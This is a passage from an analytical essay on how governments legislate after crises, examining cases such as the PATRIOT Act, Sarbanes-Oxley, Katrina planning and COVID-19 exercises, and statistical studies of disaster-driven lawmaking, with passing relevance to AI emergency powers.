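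The attacks changed this even though Iraq had not carried them out. Bush repeatedly asked whether Iraq was connected to them. Vice President Dick Cheney feared that terrorists would next use biological or nuclear weapons, which Iraq's hostile government seemed to be hiding. Ordinary Americans were not demanding an invasion until the administration began to argue for one. Congress authorised it in October 2002, by 296 to 133 in the House and 77 to 23 in the Senate, and American forces invaded in March 2003. They found no stockpiles of the weapons that had been the main justification for the invasion.

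The administration had 18 months to examine its reasons, so haste explains little of this. The faction's earlier commitment probably mattered more, because its members had settled on an answer before the evidence came in and read ambiguous intelligence as support for it. Intelligence agencies may also have overcorrected after missing the September 11 plot and underestimating Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War.

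Preparing one part of a policy can lead a government to rush into the rest. The administration was much less prepared for what followed the invasion. The State Department had worked with Iraqi exiles on plans for governing the country, but the Pentagon took charge of the occupation and largely ignored those plans. American officials then dissolved the Iraqi army, which left many thousands of armed men without work.

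### The Model State Emergency Health Powers Act

On 4 October 2001 doctors diagnosed anthrax in a Florida man, the first known victim of letters filled with the bacteria. Most legal powers over epidemics in the United States belong to the states, and many of their laws were decades old. The ACLU's *Q&A On the Model State Emergency Health Powers Act* explains that the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention paid for a model law that any state could adopt. Lawrence Gostin, a law professor at Georgetown University, led the drafting.

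Gostin's team released its first draft on 23 October, 19 days after the diagnosis, and a revised one on 21 December. According to the Center for Law and the Public's Health's *Model State Emergency Health Powers Act Transmittal Letter* (2001), the team meant both drafts to encourage discussion. Under the model law, a governor could declare a public health emergency. Officials could then take over hospitals and supplies, require tests or vaccination, and isolate people who refused.

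This was much wider than the anthrax attacks, since anthrax does not spread from person to person and quarantine would have done nothing for the victims of the letters. But Gostin was writing for other emergencies too. The preamble to *The Model State Emergency Health Powers Act*, from the Center for Law and the Public's Health, refers to epidemics as well as bioterrorism. The next emergency might well be smallpox, which does spread between people.

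Gostin defended compulsion as an old and accepted part of public health, citing school vaccination and seat-belt laws. He also argued that his text protected individuals better than most of the state laws it would replace. For example, an emergency would lapse after 30 days unless the governor renewed it, and people in quarantine could go to court.

George Annas, a health lawyer at Boston University, replied in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2002 that nobody had shown a need for compulsion. Doctors had volunteered after the September 11 attacks, and people who feared anthrax had sought out antibiotics. He thought that threatening the public with force would damage the trust that a response depends on, and that bioterrorism was mainly a federal problem. *The Model State Emergency Health Powers Act* (Blevins 2002), a report for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, called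 the model act an assault on civil liberties with a hidden agenda.

Annas was right about the anthrax letters, but they were a poor test of the law, since few people refuse antibiotics when they are frightened. Gostin's comparison with existing law also matters, because a state that rejected the model kept its old powers, which might have fewer safeguards. The model's form limited the harm it could do, because every state legislature could debate it and drop parts of it. Most eventually adopted some of its provisions. Congress had no such choice with the PATRIOT Act, because it voted on one text for the whole country.

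### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding its debts. The telecoms company WorldCom admitted in June 2002 that it had overstated its profits by billions of dollars. Congress had been working slowly on a response to Enron, but it passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act within about five weeks of WorldCom's admission. The vote was 423 to 3 in the House and 99 to 0 in the Senate, and President Bush signed the act on 30 July.

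Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, attacked it in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005). She argued that Congress had adopted old proposals from reformers of company boards, although research already available at the time gave no reason to expect them to work. Romano tested four requirements:

- Only independent directors may sit on a company's audit committee, which oversees its accounts.
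- A company's auditor may not also sell it certain other services, such as consulting.
- Companies may not lend money to their executives.
- The chief executive and the finance chief must personally certify the accounts.

In a shorter version, *Quack Corporate Governance*, she reports that no study had found a link between an independent audit committee and a company's performance, whether measured by profits, share prices or investment. The Cato Institute's *Ten Years of Quack Corporate Governance* quotes her view that the Act's provisions had "absolutely no relation" to the cause of Enron's collapse.

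That last charge goes too far. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, more for other services in 2000 than for the audit, which gave the firm a reason not to upset its client. WorldCom had lent its chief executive about $400 million. So two of the four rules addressed practices that people had reasonably found suspicious. Romano's charge is stronger for audit committees, since Enron's already consisted of outside directors and failed anyway. But a rule that addresses the scandal can still do no good, and most of her evidence is about whether the rules work.

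Her critics dispute that too. Spence and Prentice (2007), in *Sarbanes-Oxley as Quack Corporate Governance*, reject both her reading of the research and her picture of a Congress that acted blindly. John Coates of Harvard Law School, writing the same year, put more weight on the Act's new public body for inspecting auditors, which her four tests leave out. Auditors had until then largely policed themselves. He expected the benefits to last but conceded that the costs had come early and fallen heavily on small companies. Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, admits that the drafting was uneven but thinks the Act improved how companies run themselves. He adds that nobody yet had the data to settle whether some provisions were worth their cost.

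Even if Romano is right, the fault lay in which proposals Congress had ready. Reformers of company boards had spent years promoting their proposals, while researchers who had found no benefit in them had no bill to offer. Her critics' best reply is that, after years of debate, these proposals were better understood than anything Congress could have invented that July.

### Haste without a plan

Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act of 1991 shows what can go wrong when a government has prepared very little. That May, pit bull terriers badly injured a man in Lincoln and a six-year-old girl in Bradford. Newspapers demanded action, and Kenneth Baker, the home secretary, promised to rid the country of such dogs. The House of Commons dealt with his bill in a single day in June, and it became law on 25 July.

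Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 banned four kinds of dog, including any dog "of the type known as the pit bull terrier". But Britain had no official pit bull breed, and the Act did not define the type. Courts had to decide whether individual dogs looked enough like pit bulls, with expert witnesses on each side, and the owner had to prove that the dog was not one. If the owner failed, the court normally had to order the dog destroyed, however gentle it was. Parliament gave judges more discretion in 1997.

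A few months of consultation would probably have exposed this drafting fault. Vets, police officers and dog breeders could have told the Home Office that they had no reliable way to identify the banned type. In the years before the attacks, the government had considered other ways of controlling dogs but had not worked out how to enforce a ban on particular kinds. The British case is a reason for governments to prepare, because they may legislate at once even without a draft.

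| Measure | Ready beforehand | Time from event | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| USA PATRIOT Act | Powers that Congress had refused in 1995–96 | 45 days | Wider than the event |
| Iraq war | A campaign to remove Saddam Hussein | 18 months | Unrelated to the event |
| Model health powers act | Older work on reforming state health law | 19 days to first draft | Wider than the event, perhaps justifiably |
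| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Old proposals for company boards | Just under 8 months from Enron's bankruptcy | Some rules perhaps unrelated or ineffective |
| Dangerous Dogs Act | Very little | About 2 months | A ban that was hard to apply |

### Whether preparation was to blame

Preparation was partly to blame for the breadth of the PATRIOT Act. The agencies that would use the powers had kept lists of what they wanted, and the emergency let them ask for everything at once. But Attorney General John Ashcroft's staff wrote some provisions within days, and Senator Russ Feingold objected both to provisions from the agencies' lists and to newly written ones.

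Public scrutiny before the crisis did not solve the problem either. Many members of Congress who had objected to the powers in 1995 and 1996 dropped their objections in 2001. They had few compromises to fall back on, because in the earlier debate the House had mostly deleted the powers instead of working out acceptable limits. Opponents of a power might do better to write a version they could tolerate while they still have the votes to refuse it. This is uncomfortable to ask of them, because that version would also be easier to pass.

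Preparation is much more to blame when the measures are unrelated to the event. Without a faction already committed to removing Saddam Hussein, the September 11 attacks would probably not have led to the invasion of Iraq. More preparation by the same people would have made matters worse. Rival plans and investigators independent of the plan's supporters might have helped, but Congress had months to hear both and still approved the war.

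### Powers that outlast the emergency

A sunset clause in the PATRIOT Act set sixteen of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, which gave sceptics some leverage. The Nation's *Feingold to Fight Patriot Act Reauthorization* reports that Feingold, now with allies in both parties, threatened to block the renewal until the provisions ran out. They held it up for more than two months and won modest safeguards. In emptywheel's *Feingold's Opening Statement on PATRIOT Reauthorization* (2009), Feingold recalled that the review had also led Congress to reconsider secret searches, which had no expiry date.

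But the renewal of March 2006 made fourteen of the sixteen provisions permanent. By the Department of Justice's count, 89% of senators and 58% of House members voted for it, a much smaller House majority than in 2001. Section 215 and the roving wiretap provision stayed temporary, as did a 2004 power to watch foreign suspects who had no known link to any group.

Congress then extended these three provisions several times (Congressional Research Service, 2020). It twice postponed section 215's expiry without changing the text while the government was using it to collect phone records in bulk. Most of the public could not object, because the government had not told them how it interpreted the law. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board thought officials should have openly acknowledged the bulk collection during the renewals. Legislators cannot properly judge whether to renew a power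 if its main use is secret. After Snowden's disclosures, the next expiry date, in June 2015, helped force the reform.

The three powers finally lapsed on 15 March 2020, though Congress had not clearly decided to end them. According to *Government FISA Authorities Sunset With No Clear Path For Reauthorization* (2020), the expiry was a surprise and attracted little notice amid the coronavirus legislation. The government could still use the powers in investigations that had begun earlier. The Congressional Research Service (2024) still listed them as expired.

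Most of Britain's temporary coronavirus powers expired after two years, but an earlier emergency law lasted much longer. Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in November 1974, eight days after bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. The government had to ask Parliament regularly to renew the Act's powers, and Parliament kept renewing or re-enacting them until the Terrorism Act 2000 made many of them permanent.

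These results weaken the case for relying on sunset clauses. The earlier calculation assumed that a sunset clause halves the damage from a harmful law, so the law could be twice as harmful before a draft stopped being worth having. If instead the sixteen PATRIOT Act provisions did equal damage and expiry removed two of them, the damage would fall by an eighth, and the threshold would rise only from three times *G* to about 3.4 times. Even this overstates the benefit, because those two provisions lasted more than 18 years. Legislators may also accept a broader power because they expect it to be temporary.

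These powers stayed mainly because they were politically hard to remove, not because they had been prepared in advance. Once agencies rely on a power, they can always argue that removing it would be dangerous, and a legislator who lets it lapse risks being blamed for the next attack. Better preparation could make removal easier by settling beforehand what officials must disclose and who will check whether the power worked. The same rules would suit proposed AI emergency powers.

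In 2009 the Constitution Committee of the House of Lords, Britain's upper chamber, proposed rules for bills that governments rush through Parliament. Not all such bills respond to disasters, and the committee's *Fast-track Legislation* lists several that corrected mistakes in earlier laws. The committee wanted a minister to explain to the House why a bill needed to move so fast and what the government had done to allow time for scrutiny. UK Parliament's *Constitution Committee sets out fast track legislation proposals* (2009) says the minister would also have to say whether affected groups had had a chance to influence the policy.

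The committee recommended a presumption in favour of a sunset clause, with any replacement law going through the ordinary procedure. It also recommended a review of how the law had worked, ideally within a year, according to a blog that reproduces the recommendations (Washminster, *Fast Track Legislation*, 2009). Such a review would supply some of the evidence that Congress lacked when it renewed section 215.

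After a scandal over MPs' expenses, the government rushed forward a Parliamentary Standards Bill that the committee called "cobbled together" (UK Parliament, *Committee criticise fast tracking of Parliamentary Standards Bill*, 2009). In January 2010 the government agreed to justify future fast-track bills both in their explanatory notes and in a statement to the House (UK Parliament, *Lords Committee welcomes adoption of recommendations*, 2010). But Parliament can still pass a bill when the explanation is poor or missing. In a recent debate, Baroness Laing, a committee member, complained that ministers had asked the Lords to rush a bill without answering the question about a sunset clause (Parallel Parliament).

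## Plans that failed and disasters that produced no law

Advance work often has no effect. Officials may write a good plan and not carry it out, or a bill may fail even though a disaster strikes while it is pending.

### Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina

Much of New Orleans lies below sea level, behind levees that can trap floodwater as well as keep it out. In September 1998 Hurricane Georges headed for the city and turned away at the last moment. The near miss alarmed Louisiana's emergency planners, who in August 2000 asked the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to pay for a plan. According to *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the Senate homeland security committee's 2006 report on Katrina, FEMA did not answer the first request. It hired a contractor in 2001, but budget problems, arguments over the work's scope and the transfer of FEMA staff to homeland security kept interrupting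 the work.

FEMA finally received the money in March 2004 and had to spend it by the end of September. Planners normally write a plan and then test it with an exercise, but with six weeks available, they held the exercise first and used it to write the plan. In July, more than 300 people from federal, state and local agencies worked through an imaginary storm called Hurricane Pam. In the scenario, the whole city flooded, 67,000 people died, at least 200,000 needed evacuation after the storm, and hospital generators ran out of fuel.

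They left with a 120-page draft that had large gaps. FEMA had found the original proposal too expensive, so the organisers had cut six subjects, including evacuation before the storm. FEMA officials told the committee that other plans already covered evacuation, but its chair, Senator Susan Collins, blamed the cuts, according to Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006). FEMA then postponed a follow-up session because it could not find $15,000 for travel. The committee thought Louisiana should have paid for the travel.

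At the session on transport in late July 2005, participants judged that planning for buses and passengers was less than 10% complete. They wanted 600 buses and 1,200 drivers in position 50 hours before a storm arrived, but listed the supplier only as "Local/State/Federal". The city's emergency chief warned that he had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers. A month later, nobody at any level of government had arranged the buses.

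Katrina struck on 29 August. Rescue crews followed the Pam plan by taking people to the nearest high ground, from which others were supposed to drive them to medical stations. The rescues saved thousands of people, but no vehicles came to many of the drop-off points, and people waited there for days without food or water.

More than 1,500 people died, according to the committee's full report, *Hurricane Katrina*. That was far below the 67,000 deaths in the Pam exercise, but the exercise explains little of the difference, because most residents had driven out before the storm and the organisers had cut pre-storm evacuation from the exercise. The committee still concluded that Pam improved the response and would have improved it much more if the planners had finished their work. Some of the praise came from the head of the company that ran the exercise, who had an obvious interest, but state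 and local officials agreed with her.

Money was short partly because the government was concentrating on terrorism. PBS (2006) reported that only two of more than 200 homeland security exercises listed for 2004 dealt with hurricanes. FEMA's director, Michael Brown, had repeatedly told the White House that he lacked money and staff. A separate House inquiry put more weight on how people behaved once the storm was coming. "Passivity did the most damage," its members wrote, as quoted in The New York Sun's *House Report Slams Katrina Disaster Preparation*.

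### The pandemic playbook and Crimson Contagion

The National Security Council, which co-ordinates security policy for the American president, wrote a pandemic plan in 2016 after the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. Its *Playbook for Early Response to High-Consequence Emerging Infectious Disease Threats* is a 69-page list of questions to ask, agencies to consult and decisions to make at each stage of an outbreak. Its triggers include sustained human-to-human spread of a new virus anywhere in the world. The playbook named new coronaviruses as a threat, whereas most American and British pandemic plans of the time were mainly about influenza.

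Officials briefed the Trump administration on the playbook in 2017, but the administration never fully adopted it, according to Axios' *Road not taken* (2020). A council official replied that the document was dated and that newer policies had replaced it. Luciana Borio, the council's former director for medical and biodefence preparedness, told Senate investigators that the playbook was a simple roadmap of little help to public health experts and could not make up for a lack of expertise and leadership.

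The second and much larger piece of preparation was Crimson Contagion, a four-day exercise that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran in August 2019 with 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. Participants responded to an imaginary influenza that began in China, infected 110 million Americans and killed nearly 600,000. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Historically Unprepared* (2022) shows that most of the problems described in HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) recurred within weeks of the report's completion.

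| Finding from the exercise | What happened in early 2020 |
|---|---|
| HHS was supposed to lead but could not give other departments tasks | The lead passed from HHS to the vice president on 26 February and to FEMA on 19 March |
| HHS would need more than $10 billion at once | Its two emergency funds were nearly empty, and the White House asked Congress for money only in late February |
| The country could not make enough masks, needles or syringes | The national stockpile held 12.5 million N95 masks, many of them expired; an earlier official estimate put the need at 1.7 billion or more |
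| FEMA's disaster fund would probably not be available | The president opened it on 13 March by declaring an emergency |

The exercise was right about the shortages but wrong about the disaster fund. Existing plans did not provide for FEMA to lead a pandemic response, and one official described a two-hour reorganisation of the government.

Several officials told the committee that the findings came too late to use. HHS dated its report January 2020, the month of the first confirmed American case of Covid-19. Rick Bright, who ran the federal office that develops emergency drugs and vaccines, disagreed, saying that drafts had already circulated and many people had ignored them. A pandemic exercise could also have taken place earlier. FEMA staff had proposed one for the 2018 national exercise, but HHS and other agencies did not feel ready, and FEMA saw a bigger threat in hurricanes, which emergency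 planners had neglected before Katrina. In 2017 only 3% of exercises in FEMA's national programme dealt with infectious disease.

An earlier exercise might not have changed much, though, because officials had known about the worst shortages for years. The stockpile's managers never had the money to replace the masks they handed out in the 2009 influenza pandemic, and Congress had added no money to one of the emergency funds since 1999.

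It is harder to say what the playbook would have achieved. The Week's *The White House ignored a literal 'pandemic playbook'* reports Politico's judgement that it would have prompted officials to start buying medical supplies in mid-January. The government signed no large contracts for protective equipment until 21 March, although an American manufacturer had offered to expand production in January, February and March. Following the playbook could therefore have gained about two months. It could not have filled the stockpile, and leaders who were telling the public that the risk was low might have answered the playbook's questions badly.

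The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the 2022 report, had a political reason to criticise a Republican president. Still, they blamed several administrations for the lack of money and praised Operation Warp Speed, the Trump administration's vaccine programme. That programme drew on years of federal spending on research. This spending was also preparation, and it worked even though no planner had foreseen the particular virus.

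### The countries that ranked first and second

In October 2019, 45 days before the world's first suspected COVID-19 case was announced, three organisations published the Global Health Security Index, which ranked 195 countries by their readiness for epidemics. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What a Global Health Survey Found Months Before the Coronavirus Pandemic*, researchers used public information to answer 140 questions about each country and gave it a score out of 100. The United States came first with 83.5, and the average was 40.2. Britain came second (Yamey and Wenham, 2020), although Exercise Cygnus had shown three years earlier that the country could not cope with a severe pandemic. HuffPost UK's *The UK And US Were Ranked Top For Pandemic Preparedness* adds that Britain ranked first for responding rapidly.

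Both countries then suffered badly from COVID-19. In April 2020, Sustainable Development Report's *How much do we know about countries preparedness to respond to pandemics* compared the index with an early ranking of how safe 43 countries were from the virus and found no correlation. GHS Index's *The U.S. and COVID-19* replied that the index's main finding was that no country was fully prepared.

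A later study is kinder to the index. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, argued that simple death counts are misleading, because well-prepared countries tend to have older populations and to record more of their deaths. They began with estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number. They then calculated

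ratio = excess deaths ÷ deaths expected if each age group had died of COVID-19 at the American rate.

A ratio of 2 means a country had twice as many deaths as it would have had at the American rates. The world average, weighted by population, was 1.79, so the American record looks less bad on this measure. Across 183 countries, those with higher index scores tended to have lower ratios. The correlation was −0.39, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Without the adjustment for age, it was slightly positive.

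The result is fragile. It disappeared when the researchers used estimates of excess deaths from the World Health Organization or The Economist. Their main analysis also used the 2021 edition of the index, which came out after the pandemic had begun. The researchers also had a stake in the result. *Analysing COVID-19 outcomes in the context of the 2019 Global Health Security*, by Rose, Paterra and colleagues, lists three of them as staff of organisations that made the index.

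The separate parts of the index are more revealing than the total:

| Part of the index | Correlation with the death ratio |
|---|---|
| Government effectiveness | −0.60 |
| Public confidence in government | −0.37 |
| Emergency preparedness and response planning | −0.27 |
| Exercising response plans | −0.12 |
| Emergency response operation | −0.03 |

The last two figures are too small to distinguish from chance. The correlations also do not control for income, and rich countries have advantages besides effective governments, so these results do not prove that exercises are useless. But they are consistent with what happened in Washington and New Orleans, where officials held exercises but then had neither the money nor the instructions to act on them.

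### Gun laws after Sandy Hook and Uvalde

On 14 December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six staff at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Federal law required licensed gun dealers to check buyers' backgrounds but exempted private sellers. Reformers had tried for years to narrow the exemption. In 1999, after the shooting at Columbine High School, the Senate passed a measure extending the checks to private sales at gun shows, but negotiations with the House failed.

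The idea was ready in 2012, but it was April 2013 before Joe Manchin, a Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Republican, announced a compromise that might have passed. Both had top ratings from the National Rifle Association (NRA), the main gun-rights lobby. Their amendment would have required background checks for sales at gun shows and through advertisements, including online. It exempted transfers between relatives and friends and banned a national gun register.

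The background-check amendment won 54 votes to 46 in the Senate on 17 April, but Senate rules required 60. Harry Reid, the Democratic leader, supported the amendment but voted no so that he could bring it back later. Polls found that around nine in ten Americans favoured checks on all buyers. But the NRA opposed the amendment, and its members were more likely than most supporters of checks to choose a candidate on this issue alone. Even with 60 votes, the amendment would have gone to a House whose Republican leaders were reluctant to take it up.

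Opponents also pointed out that the amendment would not have stopped the massacre, because the gunman used weapons his mother had bought legally. The drug law of 1962 passed unanimously despite a similar mismatch between the law and the disaster that prompted it, so this objection was probably not decisive.

On 24 May 2022 an 18-year-old killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Ten days earlier another gunman had killed ten people in Buffalo, New York. A small bipartisan group of senators, led by the Democrat Chris Murphy and the Republican John Cornyn, announced the outline of a deal on 12 June. The Senate passed the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act by 65 to 33 on 23 June, and President Biden signed it two days later, 32 days after the Uvalde shooting.

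The new law was narrower than the 2013 amendment. It did not extend background checks to private sales in general, which was what mattered most to the amendment's opponents. It lengthened checks on buyers under 21, paid for state crisis programmes and mental health care, clarified which sellers need a dealer's licence, and made it a specific federal crime to buy a gun for someone not legally allowed to have one. The longer checks on young buyers were relevant to the Uvalde shooting, because the gunman had bought his rifles legally just after turning 18. The ban on buying for someone else was an old proposal, and a version of it had won 58 votes on the day the 2013 amendment failed.

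The 60-vote rule had not changed. The negotiators had asked in advance which measures about ten Republicans could accept and left out the rest. They also had some luck, because lawsuits and money troubles had weakened the NRA, and only two of the fifteen Republican senators who voted yes were up for re-election that autumn.

### Why the preparation was not enough

The plans failed mainly because nobody with enough power was responsible for carrying them out. Federal, state and city officials all knew that New Orleans needed buses, and each could expect one of the others to find them. The officials who wrote the playbook left office within months of finishing it, and their successors had no particular reason to defend it. In 1933 the incoming Treasury secretary avoided this problem by asking his predecessor to stay and help.

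Planners also lost money and attention between disasters. Officials first met to plan for New Orleans after Hurricane Georges, and FEMA's director became keen to pay for more planning only after the Asian tsunami of December 2004, eight months before Katrina. Small sums mattered because no official had a budget to finish the plan. A government could remove the most avoidable of these causes of failure by naming one person to finish a plan and funding that person for several years. That would not have been enough in 2020, when the White House took decisions away from the officials who had rehearsed them.

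The background-check amendment had committed sponsors, but it failed because a minority of senators could still block it and saw little risk in doing so. After the elixir deaths of 1937 and the Exxon Valdez spill, the public could blame particular companies, and the companies' allies in Congress did not want to be seen protecting them. Gun owners, by contrast, were millions of voters who had done nothing wrong and resented the suggestion that they had. In Australia, the prime minister's own party was willing to defy such voters.

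Fading attention is a weaker explanation. The four months between Sandy Hook and the vote probably reduced support for the amendment somewhat, and the 2022 negotiators were right to hurry. But the oil bill still passed after a far longer wait, because all sides accepted the need for a law. Delay does the most harm when opponents can still hope to prevent any law. Sponsors facing such opponents may do best to prepare a second, smaller bill that some of those opponents have already agreed to support.

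## Statistical studies of what legislators do after disasters

Statistical studies avoid some of the bias of picking well-known cases, because they count every event of one kind over many years, including those most people have forgotten. Three American studies cover mass shootings, hurricanes and spending on natural disasters.

### Mass shootings and state gun laws

*The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) matched 169 mass shootings between 1989 and 2014 with gun legislation in all fifty states. It counted only shootings that were unrelated to gangs, drugs or other crime and killed at least four people, including at least three who were not the attacker's relatives or partners. State legislators introduced 20,409 gun bills from 1990 to 2014, and 3,199 became law.

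The researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a state that had a shooting with the change in other states over the same period. Suppose a state's legislators introduce 16 gun bills in an ordinary year and 20 in the year after a shooting, while the number in other states rises from 16 to 18. The method would attribute two of the four extra bills to the shooting, because the state would probably have gained the other two anyway. The method works only if it is more or less random which states have shootings. The researchers checked 32 characteristics, found that only unemployment predicted where shootings occurred, and adjusted for it.

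A mass shooting increased the number of gun bills by 15% in the following year, or about 2.4 bills in the average state. The increase was larger when more people died and when television news covered guns more. Mass shootings accounted for only 0.13% of American gun deaths. By a rough estimate, each death in a mass shooting led to as many new bills as about 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides. This is good evidence that sudden, visible harms affect what legislators propose far more than their death toll would suggest.

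To find out what the new laws did, the researchers paid people to read summaries of them without knowing the state, the year or the party in power. Two readers judged whether each law tightened or loosened gun control. The results depended on who controlled the legislature:

| Change in the year after a mass shooting | Republican legislatures | Democratic legislatures |
|---|---|---|
| Gun bills introduced | +48% | +11%, possibly chance |
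| Gun laws enacted | +32% | +7%, possibly chance |
| Laws loosening gun control | +115% | A fall, possibly chance |
| Laws tightening gun control | No clear change | No clear change |

After a shooting, Republican legislatures passed more than twice as many laws loosening gun control as they otherwise would have. A shooting does not show whether more guns or fewer would have prevented it. Republican legislators mostly favoured looser laws already, and a shooting gave them an occasion to pass some and the argument that armed teachers could shoot back. If legislators were simply learning from the event, both parties should have moved in roughly the same direction. More likely, the party in power used the policy window to pass what it already wanted.

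Luca and colleagues offer a similar explanation. Parties prefer to act on issues where their own voters trust them, and supporters of gun rights were better organised than their opponents and more willing to write letters or give money. But the researchers recorded only whether each law tightened or loosened gun rules, not when its sponsors first proposed it, so they cannot show that any particular law had been proposed before the shooting it followed.

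The absence of a clear effect among Democrats may mean that Democratic legislatures did little, or that the data are too noisy to show what they did. As an exception to the party pattern, legislatures under both parties passed more laws tightening gun control after shootings that killed ten or more people. After the Parkland school shooting of 2018, Florida's Republican legislature first tightened gun laws by raising the minimum age for buying a rifle, then loosened them a year later by letting teachers carry guns. A large enough disaster may push a party beyond its own agenda, but the statistical result rests on only 11 cases, each covering one state in one year.

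The readers agreed on how to classify only about half the laws. The analysis of direction used the 37% that both judged to be clearly tightening or clearly loosening. Those laws amount to slightly less than one per state per year, so "more than doubled" may mean only about one extra law after each shooting. The method also misses any response that spread across the whole country. If the Sandy Hook shooting led legislators in every state to introduce more bills, the comparison between states would treat the increase as part of the national trend.

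### Hurricanes and climate bills

Hurricanes are useful to researchers because their paths are hard to predict, which makes the districts they hit in a given year close to random. Gagliarducci, Paserman and Patacchini (2019), in *Hurricanes, Climate Change Policies and Electoral Accountability*, examined 37 hurricanes and 868 bills meant to limit climate change in the US House of Representatives between 1989 and 2014. They counted how many of these bills each member sponsored or co-sponsored, and compared the counts for the same district in years after a hurricane and in other years.

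Members supported about 0.2 more climate bills in the year after a hurricane hit their district, an increase of roughly 15% on an average of 1.3. For example, Carlos Curbelo of Florida proposed a tax on greenhouse gas emissions in June 2018, nine months after Hurricane Irma badly damaged his district. The researchers found little sign that members were trading favours or responding to environmental lobbyists.

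The increase came mainly from members with safe seats, long experience or strong environmental records. This resembles what Republican legislatures did after shootings, but for a cause that American conservatives mostly oppose. Together the two studies suggest that legislators on either side can use a policy window to advance their existing agendas if they have the power and the motive. The evidence from climate bills is weaker, though, because co-sponsoring a bill takes little effort. The average member co-sponsored more than 100 bills of all kinds in a year.

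The same economists later extended the data to 2020. Their *Online Appendix to "Hurricanes, Climate Change Policies and Electoral Accountability"* (2025) reports a similar main result, 0.17 extra bills compared with an average of 1.05, but two of the earlier findings changed.

In the 2019 version, tornadoes had no effect on support for climate bills, which suggested that members were reacting to what they learned about the climate from hurricanes. With the longer data, tornadoes had about as large an effect as hurricanes, although people associate them less with climate change. The economists suggest that tornadoes may attract similar media attention. If so, members may have learned nothing about climate change from the storm and only gained an audience for bills they already liked.

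The earlier version also reported that members who supported climate bills after a hurricane lost votes at the next election. In the new analysis, the loss of votes is small and could be due to chance, though these members received less campaign money from individuals. The economists warn that neither result necessarily shows cause and effect.

Too few climate bills became law to estimate precisely whether hurricanes led to legislation. The appendix also counts bills that reached the House floor for debate. Gagliarducci and colleagues read the results as a sign that members were not merely posturing. This reading is generous, because the average increase could easily be due to chance, and a clearer increase among non-Republican members disappears after controlling for their other characteristics. As with shootings, it is much easier to show that disasters lead to proposals than that they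 lead to the reforms the proposals' sponsors want.

### Voters' weak reward for preparedness

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied whether voters notice when officials prepare for disasters, using American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. (Neil Malhotra, a political economist, is not the Deepak Malhotra of the gun study.) For almost every county, they compared changes in the vote for the president's party with changes in federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness during the three years before each election. Relief was mostly direct payments to people and places after a disaster. Preparedness included flood defences, training for firefighters, and planning for earthquakes and hurricanes.

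Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but, on average, showed no response to preparedness spending. In a typical year the federal government spent $3.05 billion on relief and $195 million on preparedness, or about $16 on relief for every dollar on preparedness. Relief spending in the three years before an election rose from $5 per person for the 1988 election to $68 for the 2004 election, while spending on preparedness for natural disasters fell from $1.41 to $0.53. Part of that fall reflected a shift towards preparing for terrorism after 2001.

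Healy and Malhotra also estimated the cost of this neglect by comparing the damage in each county with what the government had spent on preparedness there during the previous two election cycles. Spending 10% more reduced later damage by a little over 1%. Annual damage averaged $16.5 billion, about 85 times what the government spent on preparedness, so a small percentage reduction saved a lot of money. By their estimate, a dollar spent on preparedness avoided more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in total. Relief spending had no clear effect on later damage.

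The $15 figure is an average for past spending on natural hazards, much of which paid for physical protection, so it should not be applied to AI plans or draft laws. The researchers separately examined spending meant to make disaster response more effective, which is closer to spending on a playbook, and its effect on damage was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. They measured only damage to property and crops, so such spending might still have saved lives.

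They suggest several reasons for voters' indifference:

- Relief often arrives as a cheque, while everyone in an area shares the benefit of a flood wall.
- News programmes show rescues and rarely show planning.
- Preparedness may pay off only after the politician responsible has left office.
- Nobody can see the damage that would have happened without it.

Newer research disputes that voters are indifferent to disaster preparedness. Respondents to a survey described in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) wanted about 48% of spending to go to preparedness, far more than its actual share. Majorities supported prevention regardless of party, education or trust in government. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a summary of research from 2022, argues that legislators underestimate this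 support and could win votes by using it.

Both findings could be right. Survey respondents learn about preparedness before giving their opinion, while most voters in an election may never have heard of it. A politician who publicises spending on preparedness might therefore do better than the older study implies. But people who want a flood wall won't necessarily choose a president because one was built.

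For AI, this matters most for preparation that costs money every year, such as keeping technical staff or running exercises. Writing a contingency bill is cheaper and needs less public support. The study may help explain why FEMA and the managers of the medical stockpile struggled to get money before Katrina and COVID-19, though it doesn't show that voters caused those shortages.

### The effect of having a draft ready

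No published study appears to measure whether having a draft ready before a disaster makes a law more likely to pass afterwards, or makes the law better. The studies of shootings and hurricanes estimate an event's average effect across places where a sponsor had a bill ready and places where nobody did, so a 15% increase in bills could occur whether preparation matters a great deal or not at all.

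Poliquin, who co-wrote the gun study, expects preparation to matter. He told UCLA Anderson Review that gun-control campaigners were better organised than before and would be "ready to promote specific policies" whenever the subject returned to the news, which earlier campaigners could not do. Testing this would require a record of which states had a draft before each event. The invented figures below show how the comparison would work.

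| | Chance of a law in an ordinary year | Chance in the year after a disaster | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| States with a draft | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| States without a draft | 4% | 12% | 8 points |

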